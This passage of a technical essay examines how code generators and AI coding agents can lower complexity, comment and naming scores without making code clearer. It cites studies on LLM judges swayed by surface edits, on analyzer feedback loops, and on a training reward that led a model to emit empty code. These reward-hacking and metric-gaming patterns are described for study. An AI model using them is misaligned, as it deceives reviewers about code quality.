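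Extract Method leaves the total number of decisions unchanged, so this total is the aggregate that is hardest to lower by splitting functions. It falls when a developer merges duplicate logic, but also when conditions move out of the counted code, for instance into a configuration file. It gives no reason to divide an 800-line function, so it works better as a check alongside a per-function limit than as a replacement for one. If the highest per-function score falls and total decisions stay the same, the generator has divided the logic without simplifying it.

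If any of these totals is computed per file, a generator can lower it by moving `international_fee` to a new file, which gives the reader one more place to look. Summing over the whole project prevents this, but the result then depends mostly on how much the program does, so it is only useful for comparing versions with the same behaviour.

Call depth is the number of functions on the longest chain of calls. It measures what Ousterhout disliked in Martin's example, where the code goes through four methods to reach the replacement. Limiting call depth discourages such chains, but it also discourages useful layers. A generator can satisfy the limit by having one function call every step in turn. Because the steps then don't call each other, they need some other way to share results, such as a mutable dictionary.

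The programmer Kent Beck, who calls himself a "splitter" and Ousterhout a "lumper", suggests in *one pile* looking at the distribution of function lengths instead of length itself. Unlike a strict limit, this allows a few long functions. But splitting functions also shifts the distribution, so a target based on it would have the same weakness as the average.

Chapados and colleagues merged single-caller functions back into their callers before scoring. Doing the same here gives both versions of `shipping_fee` a score of 8. However, the merged score gives no credit for any reading the well-named helpers save, and a generator could avoid the merging by calling each helper from a second place.

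## Moving complexity into configuration, indirection and metaprogramming

Splitting a function doesn't change the number of decisions in the code, so the logic looks no simpler in a project-wide total. A generator can lower even that total by moving decisions to places the analyzer doesn't count.

Four kinds of logic escape a per-function analyzer's count of constructs such as `if`, `for` and `and`:

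- conditions in data files, which the program reads when it starts;
- conditions in strings, which the program evaluates as code;
- calls through a variable, where the function that runs depends on a value known only at run time;
- code that decorators, macros or templates generate, which appears in no source file.

Metaprogramming is code that writes or inspects other code. Developers use all four techniques for good reasons, so finding one in generated code is not evidence of gaming.

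### The tariff as a rules file

The following version of `shipping_fee` keeps the tariff in `shipping.yaml`, a file in the YAML text format:

```yaml
- when: country == "US"
  add: 5
- when: country == "US" and weight > 20
  add: 20
- when: country == "US" and weight <= 20 and express
  add: 10
- when: country != "US"
  add: 30
- when: country != "US" and weight > 20
  add: 30
- when: country != "US" and express
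  add: 20
- when: member and fee > 30
  add: -10
```

The Python code loops over the rules:

```python
RULES = yaml.safe_load(Path("shipping.yaml").read_text())

def shipping_fee(order):
    fee = 0
    for rule in RULES:
        if eval(rule["when"], {"fee": fee}, vars(order)):
            fee += rule["add"]
    return fee
```

This version returns the same fees as the original. The function has one loop and one `if`, so its cyclomatic and cognitive complexity are both 3, down from 8 and 13. Both scores would still be 3 if the company added 700 rules.

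The tariff itself has become more complicated. The file contains seven conditions and six `and`s, which make 13 decisions by McCabe's count, compared with seven in the original. The original checks the country once, but the rules check it six times because the format has no `else`.

To work out a fee, a reader now needs to know several things that ordinary Python made plain:

- The names in a `when` condition are attributes of the order, except `fee`, which is the running total.
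- Every matching rule applies. In many rule systems only the first match counts, and a reader who assumed this would price a heavy US parcel at 5 instead of 25.
- The order of the rules matters. Suppose someone adds a fuel surcharge of 3 for all parcels at the end of the file. A member sending a light parcel to France then pays 33. If the surcharge came before the discount rule, the total of 33 would qualify for the discount, and the member would pay 23.

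Development tools also become less useful. A type checker treats each condition as plain text. If someone misspells `weight` in the second rule, the program crashes only when a US order arrives, because Python skips the rest of an `and` once its left side is false. Renaming `weight` in the Python code with an editor doesn't update the rules file, and "jump to definition" doesn't work there. Test coverage becomes almost meaningless, because one light domestic order runs every line and takes both branches of the `if`, whereas the original function needed five orders for full coverage. Because `eval` runs whatever text it receives, anyone who can edit the tariff can run code on the server.

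A rules file can still be the better design if the shipping department changes fees every week and nobody there writes Python, because they can then update the tariff without waiting for a release. They would need a simpler format, with fields such as `country` and `min_weight` instead of Python expressions, and a program that checks the file before it goes live. Even a simple format can cause errors. The common Python library PyYAML, for example, reads an unquoted `NO` as "false", so a rule with `country: NO` would never match Norway. If the same developers maintain both the rules and the function, and the tariff changes once a year, the main benefit of the file is a lower score.

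### Lookup tables and dispatch

A lookup table also moves decisions into data, but it keeps the data in the code:

```python
BASE_FEE = {
    # (domestic, heavy, express): fee
    (True,  True,  True):  25,
    (True,  True,  False): 25,
    (True,  False, True):  15,
    (True,  False, False):  5,
    (False, True,  True):  80,
    (False, True,  False): 60,
    (False, False, True):  50,
    (False, False, False): 30,
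}

def shipping_fee(order):
    fee = BASE_FEE[order.country == "US", order.weight > 20, order.express]
    if order.member and fee > 30:
        fee -= 10
    return fee
```

The function scores 3 for cyclomatic and 2 for cognitive complexity, and the table's eight rows add nothing to either. This version is arguably easier to read than the original, because the base fee for a heavy express parcel abroad is on one line and a reader can check that no combination is missing. But each new yes-or-no condition doubles the size of the table, and changing the express surcharge for foreign parcels now takes two edits instead of one.

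A dispatch table stores functions instead of values, as in `HANDLERS[order.country](order)`. It has the same effect on the score, but the reader has to look up which function each key maps to.

Complexity feedback can push agents towards such tables. Chapados and colleagues gave coding agents complexity reports that also advised consolidating repeated branches with shared logic, lookup tables or dispatch functions where appropriate. The comparison group's reminder gave the same advice, so that alone can't explain why the agents with reports wrote fewer branches. For three of the four models on the benchmark where agents extend their own programs, the number of branches fell by more than the number of lines, which dropped by only 3 to 10 percent. But the count includes only branches in code, so it falls whether an agent removes a duplicate condition or moves a condition into a dictionary.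 The researchers did not measure how much of the drop came from each.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science undergraduates predicted the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. In some versions, an obfuscation tool had rerouted the control flow through a dispatcher. In JavaScript, for example, the tool replaced operators such as `<` with an object of small helper functions, and in Python, it added a loop that stepped through numbered states. Students found the rerouted functions harder to follow, predicting the output correctly 34.2 percent of the time, compared with 40.5 percent for the plain ones. When the tool also replaced the names with uninformative ones, they were right 31.1 percent of the time.

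The students who called themselves experts did almost as well with the dispatcher as without it, but they did best, at 56 percent, on code with deliberately misleading names. Le and colleagues suggest that experts rely less on names. Noise seems at least as likely, because relying less on names would not make misleading names better than good ones. A developer's dispatch table would also normally have helpful keys and less clutter, so it probably hurts comprehension less than the obfuscated code did.

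### Registries, plug-ins and reflection

A registry is a dispatch table that functions add themselves to:

```python
TARIFFS = {}

def tariff(country):
    def register(function):
        TARIFFS[country] = function
        return function
    return register

@tariff("US")
def domestic_fee(order):
    ...

def base_fee(order):
    return TARIFFS[order.country](order)
```

The decorator `@tariff("US")` runs when Python loads the file and adds the function below it to the dictionary. `base_fee` has the best possible scores, 1 and 0, no matter how many countries there are.

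A reader who wants to know the fee for France has to search the whole project for `tariff("FR")`. The search finds nothing if a file registers all the EU countries in a loop. If the program never imports the file with the French tariff, `base_fee` fails for French orders even though the tariff function exists.

Reflection removes even the dictionary, because the program builds the function's name as text:

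```python
def base_fee(order):
    return getattr(tariffs, "fee_" + order.country.lower())(order)
```

Here `tariffs` is a module with functions such as `fee_us` and `fee_fr`. A search for `fee_us` finds its definition but no calls to it, so a colleague cleaning up unused code might delete it.

Registries and reflection are worth the trouble when people need to extend a program without editing it. The testing tool pytest runs every function whose name starts with `test_`, which saves developers from keeping a list of tests. Generated code works well when it behaves the same way in every project, because readers don't need to see it. Python's `@dataclass` decorator, for example, writes a class's constructor and comparison method. But every new colleague has to learn what a decorator does if it exists in only one project.

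Agents also have trouble with existing extension points. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) tested AI systems on 21 C++ tasks that required changing a codebase without damaging its structure. Edits that had to extend the code through its existing abstractions passed 26.1 percent of the time, and those that had to control dependencies passed 4.3 percent. Of 483 edits, 64 worked but had the wrong structure. This is a particular problem for registries. If an agent adds a country with a new `if` instead of registering it, a reader has to check two places to find a fee, which is worse than either design alone.

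### Inheritance and delegation

Object-oriented programs can replace a condition with classes. If domestic and foreign orders are separate classes, each with its own `fee` method, the program checks the country once, when it creates the order, instead of in the fee calculation. The complexity score of each method falls, but the reader of a call such as `order.fee()` has to work out which class the order belongs to.

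Following a call gets harder when classes inherit from one another. A method in a parent class may call another method that a child class has overridden, so the reader has to move up and down the hierarchy. In 1989, Taenzer, Ganti and Podar compared this to riding a yo-yo, and programmers now call it the yo-yo problem.

In *A Controlled Experiment on Inheritance Depth as a Cost Factor*, Prechelt, Unger and colleagues measured how inheritance depth affects maintenance. They wrote three versions of a Java program that displays stock prices, with zero, three and five levels of inheritance. In two experiments, 57 graduate and 58 undergraduate students changed the program using a class diagram. The table describes the program in the first experiment and one of the tasks, adding a new kind of price table.

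| | No inheritance | 3 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the program | 2,470 | 1,344 | 1,200 |
| Methods to understand | 13 | 16 | 17 |
| Moves up or down the hierarchy | 0 | 17 | 21 |

Students took less time to maintain the programs with less inheritance. The version without inheritance was twice as long as the five-level version because it repeated code that the other versions shared through inheritance. A generator that minimized line count or duplication would therefore have chosen the version that took longer to change.

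Earlier results differed. John Daly's group, using much shorter programs, found that three levels of inheritance made maintenance easier than none, while five levels tended to make it harder. When Cartwright repeated the three-level comparison with ten students, those working on the program without inheritance needed 40 percent less time. Prechelt and colleagues concluded that depth itself hardly matters and that the number of methods a maintainer has to understand explains maintenance time much better. A limit on inheritance depth would therefore be a poor target too.

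None of the experiment's three versions used polymorphism, in which the method that runs depends on the object's class. The experiment shows the harm from spreading shared code over a class hierarchy, but replacing conditions with classes may do more or less harm.

Delegation adds indirection without inheritance by having each object pass part of the work to another. Arisholm and Sjøberg (2004), in *Evaluating the Effect of a Delegated versus Centralized Control Style*, tested it with 99 professional developers and 59 students. Each participant made a series of changes to one of two versions of a Java program that simulates a coffee machine. In the centralized version, the front panel stored the prices and contained the steps for making every drink. In the delegated version, each product stored its own price and recipe, and the recipe controlled the dispensers. Many experts prefer the delegated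 design. Rebecca Wirfs-Brock wrote that such an architecture "feels like object design at its best".

On average, the delegated version took more time to change and led to more defects, especially among students and junior consultants. Arisholm summarizes the results in *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, writing that only senior developers seemed to have the skills to benefit from delegation. Arisholm attributes this to the way novices understand code, which is by tracing it step by step. That is harder when the steps are in many objects. A language model that learned design from expert writing might favor delegation by default, and its code would then suit only the most experienced readers.

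### Dense expressions and regular expressions

Dense expressions hide decisions inside a single line. The arithmetic version of `shipping_fee` and the `weekday` function do this with multiplication and character codes. Regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, are a more common example:

```python
def valid_postcode(code):
    pattern = r"\d{5}(-\d{4})?|[A-Z]\d[A-Z] ?\d[A-Z]\d"
    return re.fullmatch(pattern, code) is not None
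```

The function accepts US and Canadian postcodes. Its regular expression contains three choices: which country the code is from, whether a US code includes the optional last four digits, and whether a Canadian code includes a space. An analyzer counts none of them, so the function scores 1 for cyclomatic complexity and 0 for cognitive complexity. Making the pattern ten times longer would barely change the function's Halstead volume, because the whole string counts as one operand.

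For this task, the regular expression is probably the right choice. The same check with loops and `if` statements would be longer and easier to get wrong. A reader who knows the notation can also compare the pattern with the official format almost symbol by symbol. Short built-in functions can also replace a branch and make the code clearer. For example, `max(fee, 10)` sets a minimum fee.

Long regular expressions are harder to read. Python lets programmers spread one over several lines and comment on each part, which helps the reader a good deal. This doesn't change the complexity score, so optimizing the score doesn't favor this layout.

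### How often models over-abstract

*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes an AI coding assistant whose instructions ask for code with "minimal indirection" because its developers believe that language models tend to add unnecessary abstractions, helper classes and levels of indirection. They give no measurements to support this.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, selected agents' successful solutions to real programming issues where the agent's code was longer than the human solution. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged why each was longer. The models labelled about 10 percent "overengineered", a category for needless classes, configuration options, wrappers, decorators and factories. Wordy implementation was far more common, at around 60 percent.

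The 10 percent figure may be too low because the length comparison ignored newly created files, so a solution that put a needless layer in its own file could escape the sample. It may also be too high because the researchers told the judges to assume that the human solution was minimal and optimal, which makes any extra structure look unnecessary.

A larger study, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), found little difference between agents and people in how much unnecessary code they changed. The researchers took 7,660 successful solutions from 18 models, undid each block of changed code separately, and reran the tests to see whether the solution still worked. On the main benchmark, an average of 88.7 percent of the agents' code blocks were necessary to pass the tests, compared with 86.4 percent for human developers. When the researchers also checked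 behaviour that the tests missed, the human developers' average was 4.5 percentage points higher than the agents'.

This method is not suited to finding needless indirection. If an agent adds a factory class and calls it from the rest of its solution, removing the class breaks the program, so the class counts as necessary. Removing the class and its calls together might leave a simpler program that works, but the method tests one block at a time. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that blocks that are necessary individually may be removable as a group.

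Refactoring provides more direct evidence that structure can grow while scores improve. *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (2026) describes a project in which AI reorganized an application's front end into layers. The number of functions and components rose from 806 to 1,022, while average cyclomatic complexity fell from 2.24 to 2.13. Subtracting one from each average and multiplying by the number of functions and components gives about 1,000 decisions before and 1,155 after. The code therefore contained about 16 percent more decisions, matching the 16.1 percent growth in lines, although the lower average made it look simpler. The paper attributes the growth to deliberate modularization, which may well have helped, but the lower average is not evidence that it did.

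Complexity can also move into the parameters that functions pass to one another. When Hagatulah and colleagues had an agent refactor Java programs with feedback from CodeScene's analyzer, the number of functions with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825. Without the feedback, it rose less than half as much. The analyzer flagged these functions, but the programs' average score still went up because the improvements in complexity outweighed the new warnings.

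### Measurements that follow the complexity

Several measurements can follow decisions out of the code. The table applies them to the original `shipping_fee` and the version with a rules file.

| Measurement | Original | Rules file |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity of `shipping_fee` | 8 | 3 |
| Decisions in the Python code | 7 | 2 |
| Decisions in the code and the rules | 7 | 15 |
| Files to open to work out a fee | 1 | 2 |

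A complexity counter can include configuration by parsing each condition in the rules file and adding its decisions to the total. A generator can avoid this by moving the rules somewhere the counter does not read, such as a database, or by writing them in an invented format. It can also replace conditions with arithmetic, such as setting `add` to `5 + 20 * (weight > 20)`. A stricter counter could count every row of data as a decision, but then a list of 200 country names would score as more complex than the whole tariff.

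The depth of call resolution is the number of places a reader has to look to get from a call to the code that runs. An ordinary function call has a depth of 1, because the reader goes straight to the definition. The registry has a depth of 3: the dictionary, the line that registers the function, and the function itself. Prechelt and colleagues used a similar measure when they counted moves up and down the hierarchy. A tool has to assign a high depth to calls it can't resolve, or reflection will get the best score. A generator can also reduce the depth by merging everything into one large function, so the measure needs to be paired with a per-function complexity limit.

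The most direct measurement is to ask people a question about the program, such as what a member pays to send a heavy express parcel to France, and count the files they open to answer it. The finding that maintenance time depends mainly on how many methods people have to understand supports this approach. A generator could lower the count by putting the whole program in one file, so it is better to also count the functions people read. If the generator knows the questions in advance, it can put the answers in a comment at the top of the file, but they will be wrong as soon as the tariff changes.

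## Comments, names and formatting that satisfy rules without informing the reader

Comments, names and formatting do not affect what a program does, so a generator can satisfy rules about them without changing the logic or risking a failed test. Most of these rules check only form, such as whether a docstring exists or how long a name is. Simões and Venson note that static analyzers measure documentation as a percentage of the code and check names only for length or against a dictionary. Human reviewers have to judge what the comments and names mean.

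### Docstrings that repeat the signature

The Python tool interrogate lists the functions, classes and modules that lack a docstring, and teams can run it automatically on new code. Both of these docstrings satisfy it:

```python
def shipping_fee(order):
    """Calculate the shipping fee.

    Args:
        order: The order.

    Returns:
        The shipping fee.
    """
```

```python
def shipping_fee(order):
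    """Return the fee in US dollars for one parcel.

Weight is in kilograms, and exactly 20 counts as light.
    Heavy US parcels cost the same with or without express,
    because the carrier has only one service for them.

    Members save 10 on fees above 30 but nothing on exactly 30.
    """
```

The boilerplate version repeats the function and parameter names from the line above. The other version gives edge cases, along with units and a reason that are invented for this example. A colleague could work out from the code that a parcel of exactly 20 is charged the light rate, but not that the 20 means kilograms.

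People wrote boilerplate comments long before language models did. Louis and Barr (2018), in *Deep Learning to Detect Redundant Method Comments*, found that redundant comments were common in popular open-source Java projects. One comment in their paper restates the method's name twice, while another, on a method that returns the minimum part size for uploads, warns that setting the value too low slows transfers. Common tags in Javadoc, Java's documentation format, were at least twice as predictable from the code as free-form sentences. This may be because a template has a slot for every parameter and return value, which programmers fill even when they have nothing to add.

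Louis and Barr suggest that redundant comments do harm because they clutter the code, need updating when it changes, and make programmers think the code is well explained when the design reasons are missing. A comment coverage score of 100 percent can create the same false impression about a whole project.

Generated comments can also be wrong. In a manual evaluation of 540 generated comments, *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024) found that language models were the best generators available but made many factual errors. Current models probably make fewer, but a coverage rule requires a description of every function, including any the model has misread, and counts an incorrect docstring the same as a correct one.

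Experiments in which models read the comments can separate the effect of a comment's form from the effect of its content. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took comments that a stronger model had written for a programming problem, put them at the start of a weaker model's answer, and let the weaker model write the rest. Comments from correct solutions raised the share of problems the weaker models solved by 17.2 percentage points on average. When the researchers made one step in the comments wrong but kept the length and tone the same, the gain disappeared. Comments about a different problem lowered the share by 20.8 points.

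Pan and colleagues also tried to get models to write equally useful comments for themselves. Their ten prompts changed the amount and style of the comments, but the best result recovered only about 24 percent of the gain. Telling a model to comment more therefore changes the form of its comments more reliably than their content. These experiments tested how comments help a model write new code, not how they help people maintain it. Evidence on whether comments in general help people is mixed, although Pan and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Tenny in which informative comments improved comprehension.

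### A 20 percent comment share is worth 23 points

Radon's Maintainability Index includes a bonus that depends only on the percentage of comment lines. For a share of 20 percent, the formula converts 20 degrees to 0.349 radians and gives

50 × sin(√(2.4 × 0.349)) = 50 × sin(0.915) = 39.6

Rescaled by 100/171, this is 23.2 points out of 100. Radon's documentation gives the coefficient as 2.4, but the source code of kimun, another metrics tool, uses 2.46 and describes this as matching Radon's implementation. With 2.46 the bonus is 23.4 points, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

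| Comment share | Bonus on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 |
| 5% | 12.9 |
| 10% | 17.6 |
| 20% | 23.2 |
| 40% | 28.1 |

The first few comments earn the most. Reaching 1 percent adds almost 6 points, while going from 20 to 40 percent adds only 5.

To gain 23.2 points by simplifying the logic, a developer would have to remove 172 decisions, because each one lowers the score by only 0.23 points before rescaling. Cutting both the code's length and its Halstead volume to about a sixth would have the same effect. A file with 500 lines of code, a volume of 10,000 and a total cyclomatic complexity of 97 scores almost 0, the bottom of the scale, if it has no comments. With a 20 percent comment share it scores 23 and gets Radon's top grade, even if every comment is "do the next step".

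Docstrings also get the bonus. According to Radon's *Command-line Usage*, the index counts multi-line strings as comments unless the user turns this off. The two docstrings for `shipping_fee` have the same number of lines, so both raise its index by roughly 25 to 29 points, depending on how a tool counts blank lines and calculates the percentage.

Visual Studio's version of the maintainability index ignores comments. The version in big-code-analysis counts them, but its code takes the sine in the comment term without first converting to radians. A comment percentage of 1 would then add 50 points before rescaling, and a percentage of 10 would subtract 49. A generator optimizing the index could learn to add comments or to remove them, depending on the tool.

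A comment bonus can also favor generated code before anyone optimizes for the bonus. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that AI-generated files had a higher comment ratio than human-written ones.

### Names that pass every rule

Naming rules usually set a minimum length and a pattern, such as lower-case words joined by underscores. Some tools also check for dictionary words. Cosmetic renaming changes a name to satisfy such rules without making it more informative. The table shows four names for the condition `order.country == "US"`:

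| Name | Three or more characters | Right pattern | Dictionary words | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `u` | no | yes | no | nothing |
| `flag_value` | yes | yes | yes | nothing useful |
| `is_international` | yes | yes | yes | the opposite of the truth |
| `is_domestic` | yes | yes | yes | the meaning of the condition |

A generator that replaces `u` with `flag_value` clears the warning but adds text without adding information. `is_international` is worse if the flag is also true for some US customers, because a colleague might use it to add a customs charge and bill them for it. In Feitelson's experiment, some of the original names in library functions misled readers.

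Formatting rules have even less to do with meaning. The version of `shipping_fee` that replaces branches with arithmetic has no line over 79 characters, and an automatic formatter would only adjust its spacing. A line limit can make code harder to read if a generator meets it by shortening good names.

### How LLM judges respond to surface edits

Unlike a length rule, an LLM judge can consider what a name or comment means. The sensitivity to names and comments that Simões and Venson observed is desirable in a readability judge, as long as the scores move in the right direction.

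Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* that surface edits can also mislead models that judge code. They collected 200 beginner-level competition problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and removed all comments. Six models judged whether each solution was correct. The researchers then made six kinds of edits that did not change what the code did, and every model's verdicts shifted.

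The table gives results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python. A perfect judge would accept 100 percent of the correct solutions and none of the incorrect ones.

| Edit | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 88.1% | 48.2% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 81.3% | 39.8% |
| Comment implying a beginner author | 76.0% | 32.2% |
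| Comments describing the wrong task | 68.8% | 23.5% |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| One unused function added | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| Eight unused functions added | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Random variable names made the judge accept more solutions, both correct and incorrect. In a follow-up test with names of 1 to 48 random characters, single letters made the judge stricter and all longer names made it more lenient. If a team used such a judge to select or reward code, the generator could benefit from long names, unused functions and comments that praise the code. Kadam similarly notes that length bias distorts LLM judges.

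Asking the judge to write test cases before giving a verdict helped only a little. The average shift fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points for incorrect solutions and from 5.2 to 4.2 for correct ones. The judge's accuracy on unedited code also dropped, from 71.6 to about 66.8 percent.

These judges assessed correctness, not clarity, and the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far behind current ones. Newer judges may be more consistent. A team can test its own judge by replacing variable names with random ones in a sample of files and checking that the readability score falls.

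### Clean style and a lower Maintainability Index in SWE-CI

The same code can also do well on one formal score and badly on another. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents maintain software over many rounds of change. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real Python project and aims for a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. One agent, the architect, examines the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. This cycle repeats up to 20 times.

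On the tasks that each model solved, the researchers compared its code with the human developers' version on two scores. On Pylint, a Python linter that scores adherence to conventions such as line length and naming, 15 of the 20 models beat the human code more often than they lost to it. On the Maintainability Index, all 20 did worse than the human code. The models also changed fewer lines than the developers had.

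Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' code tends to be "superficially clean but intrinsically complex". They suggest that models learn explicit local conventions more easily than overall structure, and that the developers' extra lines went toward abstraction and modularity.

The Pylint result supports the first half of this conclusion, but the maintainability index is weak evidence for the second. On the 100-point scale, removing ten decisions from a file adds about 1.3 points, while halving its length and volume adds 8.7. A lower index is therefore more likely to reflect larger files than more complicated logic. Arie van Deursen called the index problematic in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”* (2014). Chen and colleagues do not specify which version of the index they used, so their scores may include a comment bonus.

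The instructions may also explain part of the gap. The programmer agent's prompt told it to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope. The human developers had no such limit, and their version includes whatever restructuring they did over several months. If they moved part of a growing module into a new file, the index for each file would rise. An agent that followed its instructions would have left the module alone. All 20 models had the same instructions and were compared with the same human code, so their agreement doesn't rule out this explanation.

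Chen and colleagues may still be right that the models neglected structure. Agents in the study by Orlanski and colleagues also tended to add new logic to existing functions. SWE-CI has more direct evidence of trouble with maintenance, since most models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. But that result reflects the models' skill as well as the quality of their earlier code. Testing whether agents could more easily extend projects with a higher index could help separate the two, but the paper reports no such comparison.

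These results show that a team using only Pylint would have preferred most of the models' code to the developers', while a team using only the index would have preferred the developers' code. They do not show metric gaming, because no one had asked the agents to optimize either score.

### When formal rules help readers

Formal rules work well when following them directly helps the reader, as with consistent spacing. If everyone uses the same formatter, a reviewer comparing two versions sees only real changes. The formatter also determines the layout, so a code generator can't game the spacing rules.

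Naming patterns also help readers. Python classes conventionally start with a capital letter and functions do not, so a reader can guess that `Order(...)` creates an object and `shipping_fee(...)` computes something. A minimum name length discourages single-letter names, which slowed developers down in the experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues.

A docstring rule makes sense for a library that other teams use. According to interrogate's documentation, Python's `help()` command and documentation generators such as Sphinx rely on docstrings. Even a plain summary can save a caller from opening the source file. Louis and Barr similarly note that a short summary of a long method may add no new facts but still save the reader a lot of work.

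A missing-docstring warning can prompt a developer who knows that a weight is in kilograms to write it down. A generator that sees only the code doesn't have this information, so it can only restate the code or guess. Giving the generator the specification or the discussion behind a change would help more than raising the coverage threshold.

### Checks on content

Some tools test what a comment contains. CRAIC, by Louis and Barr, looks for redundancy. It trains a language model to predict comments from code, then measures how probable each sentence is, given the method below it. A highly predictable sentence probably adds little, and the scores agreed well with people's judgments of whether the code already implied the sentence.

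Low redundancy would be a poor target by itself. Louis and Barr point out that an unrelated comment pasted from the Linux kernel would also be hard to infer from the code. A generator could therefore improve its score by writing something irrelevant or false.

Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, check accuracy by running the code:

1. A language model turns the documentation of a method into unit tests.
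2. The tool runs the tests on the existing code and stops if they all pass.
3. If any fail, the model writes a new version of the method from the documentation alone, and the tool runs the tests on that too.
4. The tool reports a mismatch if at least one test fails on the existing code and passes on the new version, and no test does the opposite.

The new version guards against faulty tests, which would normally fail on both versions. One of the paper's examples is `startsWithAny`, a method in a widely used Java library. It was documented as case-insensitive, but the code was case-sensitive, and the developers later corrected the documentation. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini directly whether the documentation and code were inconsistent, it usually answered no. On further projects in Java, C# and Rust, CASCADE found 13 previously unknown mismatches, and developers have fixed 10 of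 them.

*DocPrism* (2025) reports that models given standard prompts flagged far too many functions as inconsistent with their documentation, often because the documentation left out some detail of the code. A generator that revised its docstrings until such a model stopped flagging them would probably end up describing every line of code.

Accuracy tests and redundancy scores can each catch bad docstrings that the other misses. The boilerplate docstring for `shipping_fee` contains no claim that a test could refute, so CASCADE would pass it, but a redundancy score should flag it. An irrelevant or false docstring might escape the redundancy score, but tests can catch it if it contains false claims about behaviour.

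Neither check can confirm everything in the informative docstring. Tests can verify that a parcel of exactly 20 is charged the light rate and that a fee of exactly 30 gets no discount, but not that the weight is in kilograms or that the carrier has only one service for heavy parcels. A generator could invent the last two details and pass, so someone who knows the shipping contract has to check them.

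## What models do when static analysis is the feedback or the reward

A docstring that repeats the function's name can come from habit as easily as from pressure to satisfy a metric. Feedback loops and training rewards based on static analysis apply that pressure directly, because the model either receives the analyzer's findings or is trained on its score. In experiments with both, the number of reported issues falls sharply, while the clarity of the code changes much less.

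### An analyzer loop step by step

Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, tested a loop on 470 security-sensitive Python tasks. It uses Pylint and Bandit, an analyzer that looks for security flaws, and works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes a program for the task.
2. Bandit and Pylint list its issues, and the loop adds up their weights. A security flaw weighs 10, 20 or 30 depending on severity, and every Pylint message on style, errors or structure weighs 3.
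3. The loop picks some of the issues, favouring heavy ones, and inserts a description of each at the line it concerns.
4. The model returns a revised program.
5. The loop runs the task's tests and both analyzers on the revision. A program's fitness is minus its total weight if it passes every test, and minus infinity otherwise.
6. The revision replaces the old program if its fitness is at least as high, and the loop returns to step 2, for up to ten rounds.

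With two issues per round, the share of programs with a security finding fell from 45 to 13 percent, and the share with a convention message (naming, docstrings and layout) fell from 86 to 18 percent. The share that passed the tests rose from 37 to 47 percent, probably because the loop also returned test errors to the model.

Much of the readability gain came from rules that are easy to satisfy. The model resolved 83 to 89 percent of Pylint's missing-docstring messages, which disappear whether or not the new docstring contains any information. Only three kinds of issue became more common, including the warning for functions with too many branches.

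The tests protect only programs that pass them. If the old and the revised program both fail, the loop keeps the one with the lower total weight. This rule would favor an empty file, which has no issues. It would also favor a file that Python can't parse, because Pylint then reports a single syntax error with a weight of 3 and checks nothing else. More than half of the programs still failed after ten rounds. Syntax errors were among the ten most common issues in the final programs, although Blyth and colleagues did not examine whether the rule contributed to them.

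One of their examples shows how a fix can satisfy an analyzer and break the code. A function counted the rows of a database table and inserted the table's name into the SQL query as text, which can let an attacker change the query. Bandit flagged the line, and GPT-4o replaced it with this:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

Passing values separately is the standard protection against SQL injection, and the paper treats the issue as resolved. But the code uses a placeholder for the table name, which SQLite doesn't allow, so the call always fails. The function catches the error, prints a message and returns `None` for every table. A test on a real table would expose this mistake, which the analyzer cannot detect.

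### Static analysis as a training reward

A reward moves the analyzer from the revision stage into training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, did this with a method called REAL. It uses reinforcement learning and gives each program the reward

r = α × r_quality + (1 − α) × r_function

Here r_quality is 1 if the analyzer finds no problem and 0 otherwise, and r_function is the share of unit tests the program passes. A program that cannot run gets −1. For maintainability, the analyzer is MyPy, which finds missing type annotations and mismatched types in Python code but does not check names, nesting or length.

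In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone, and the model learned to produce empty code or comments. They don't report how often this happened, but they later trained models on each part of the reward separately. The table shows the percentage of 519 programming problems that two sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model succeeded on.

| Reward | 0.5B: passes tests | 0.5B: passes MyPy | 0.5B: both | 7B: passes tests | 7B: passes MyPy | 7B: both |
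|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| Tests only | 25.1 | 17.3 | 7.5 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| MyPy only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| Tests and MyPy | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

With MyPy as the only reward, the small model's programs almost always passed type checking but almost never worked. The larger model lost only 2.5 points on the tests, probably in part because it could already solve most of the problems and could easily earn the reward by adding annotations to working programs. A reward based on quality alone may therefore do the most harm on tasks where a model is weakest.

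Adding the tests made both models better at solving the problems than they were before training. The tests do not remove subtler failures, because any program that passes them and MyPy gets the maximum reward. The table applies the formula to versions of `shipping_fee`, with α = 0.5 because REAL averages the two parts.

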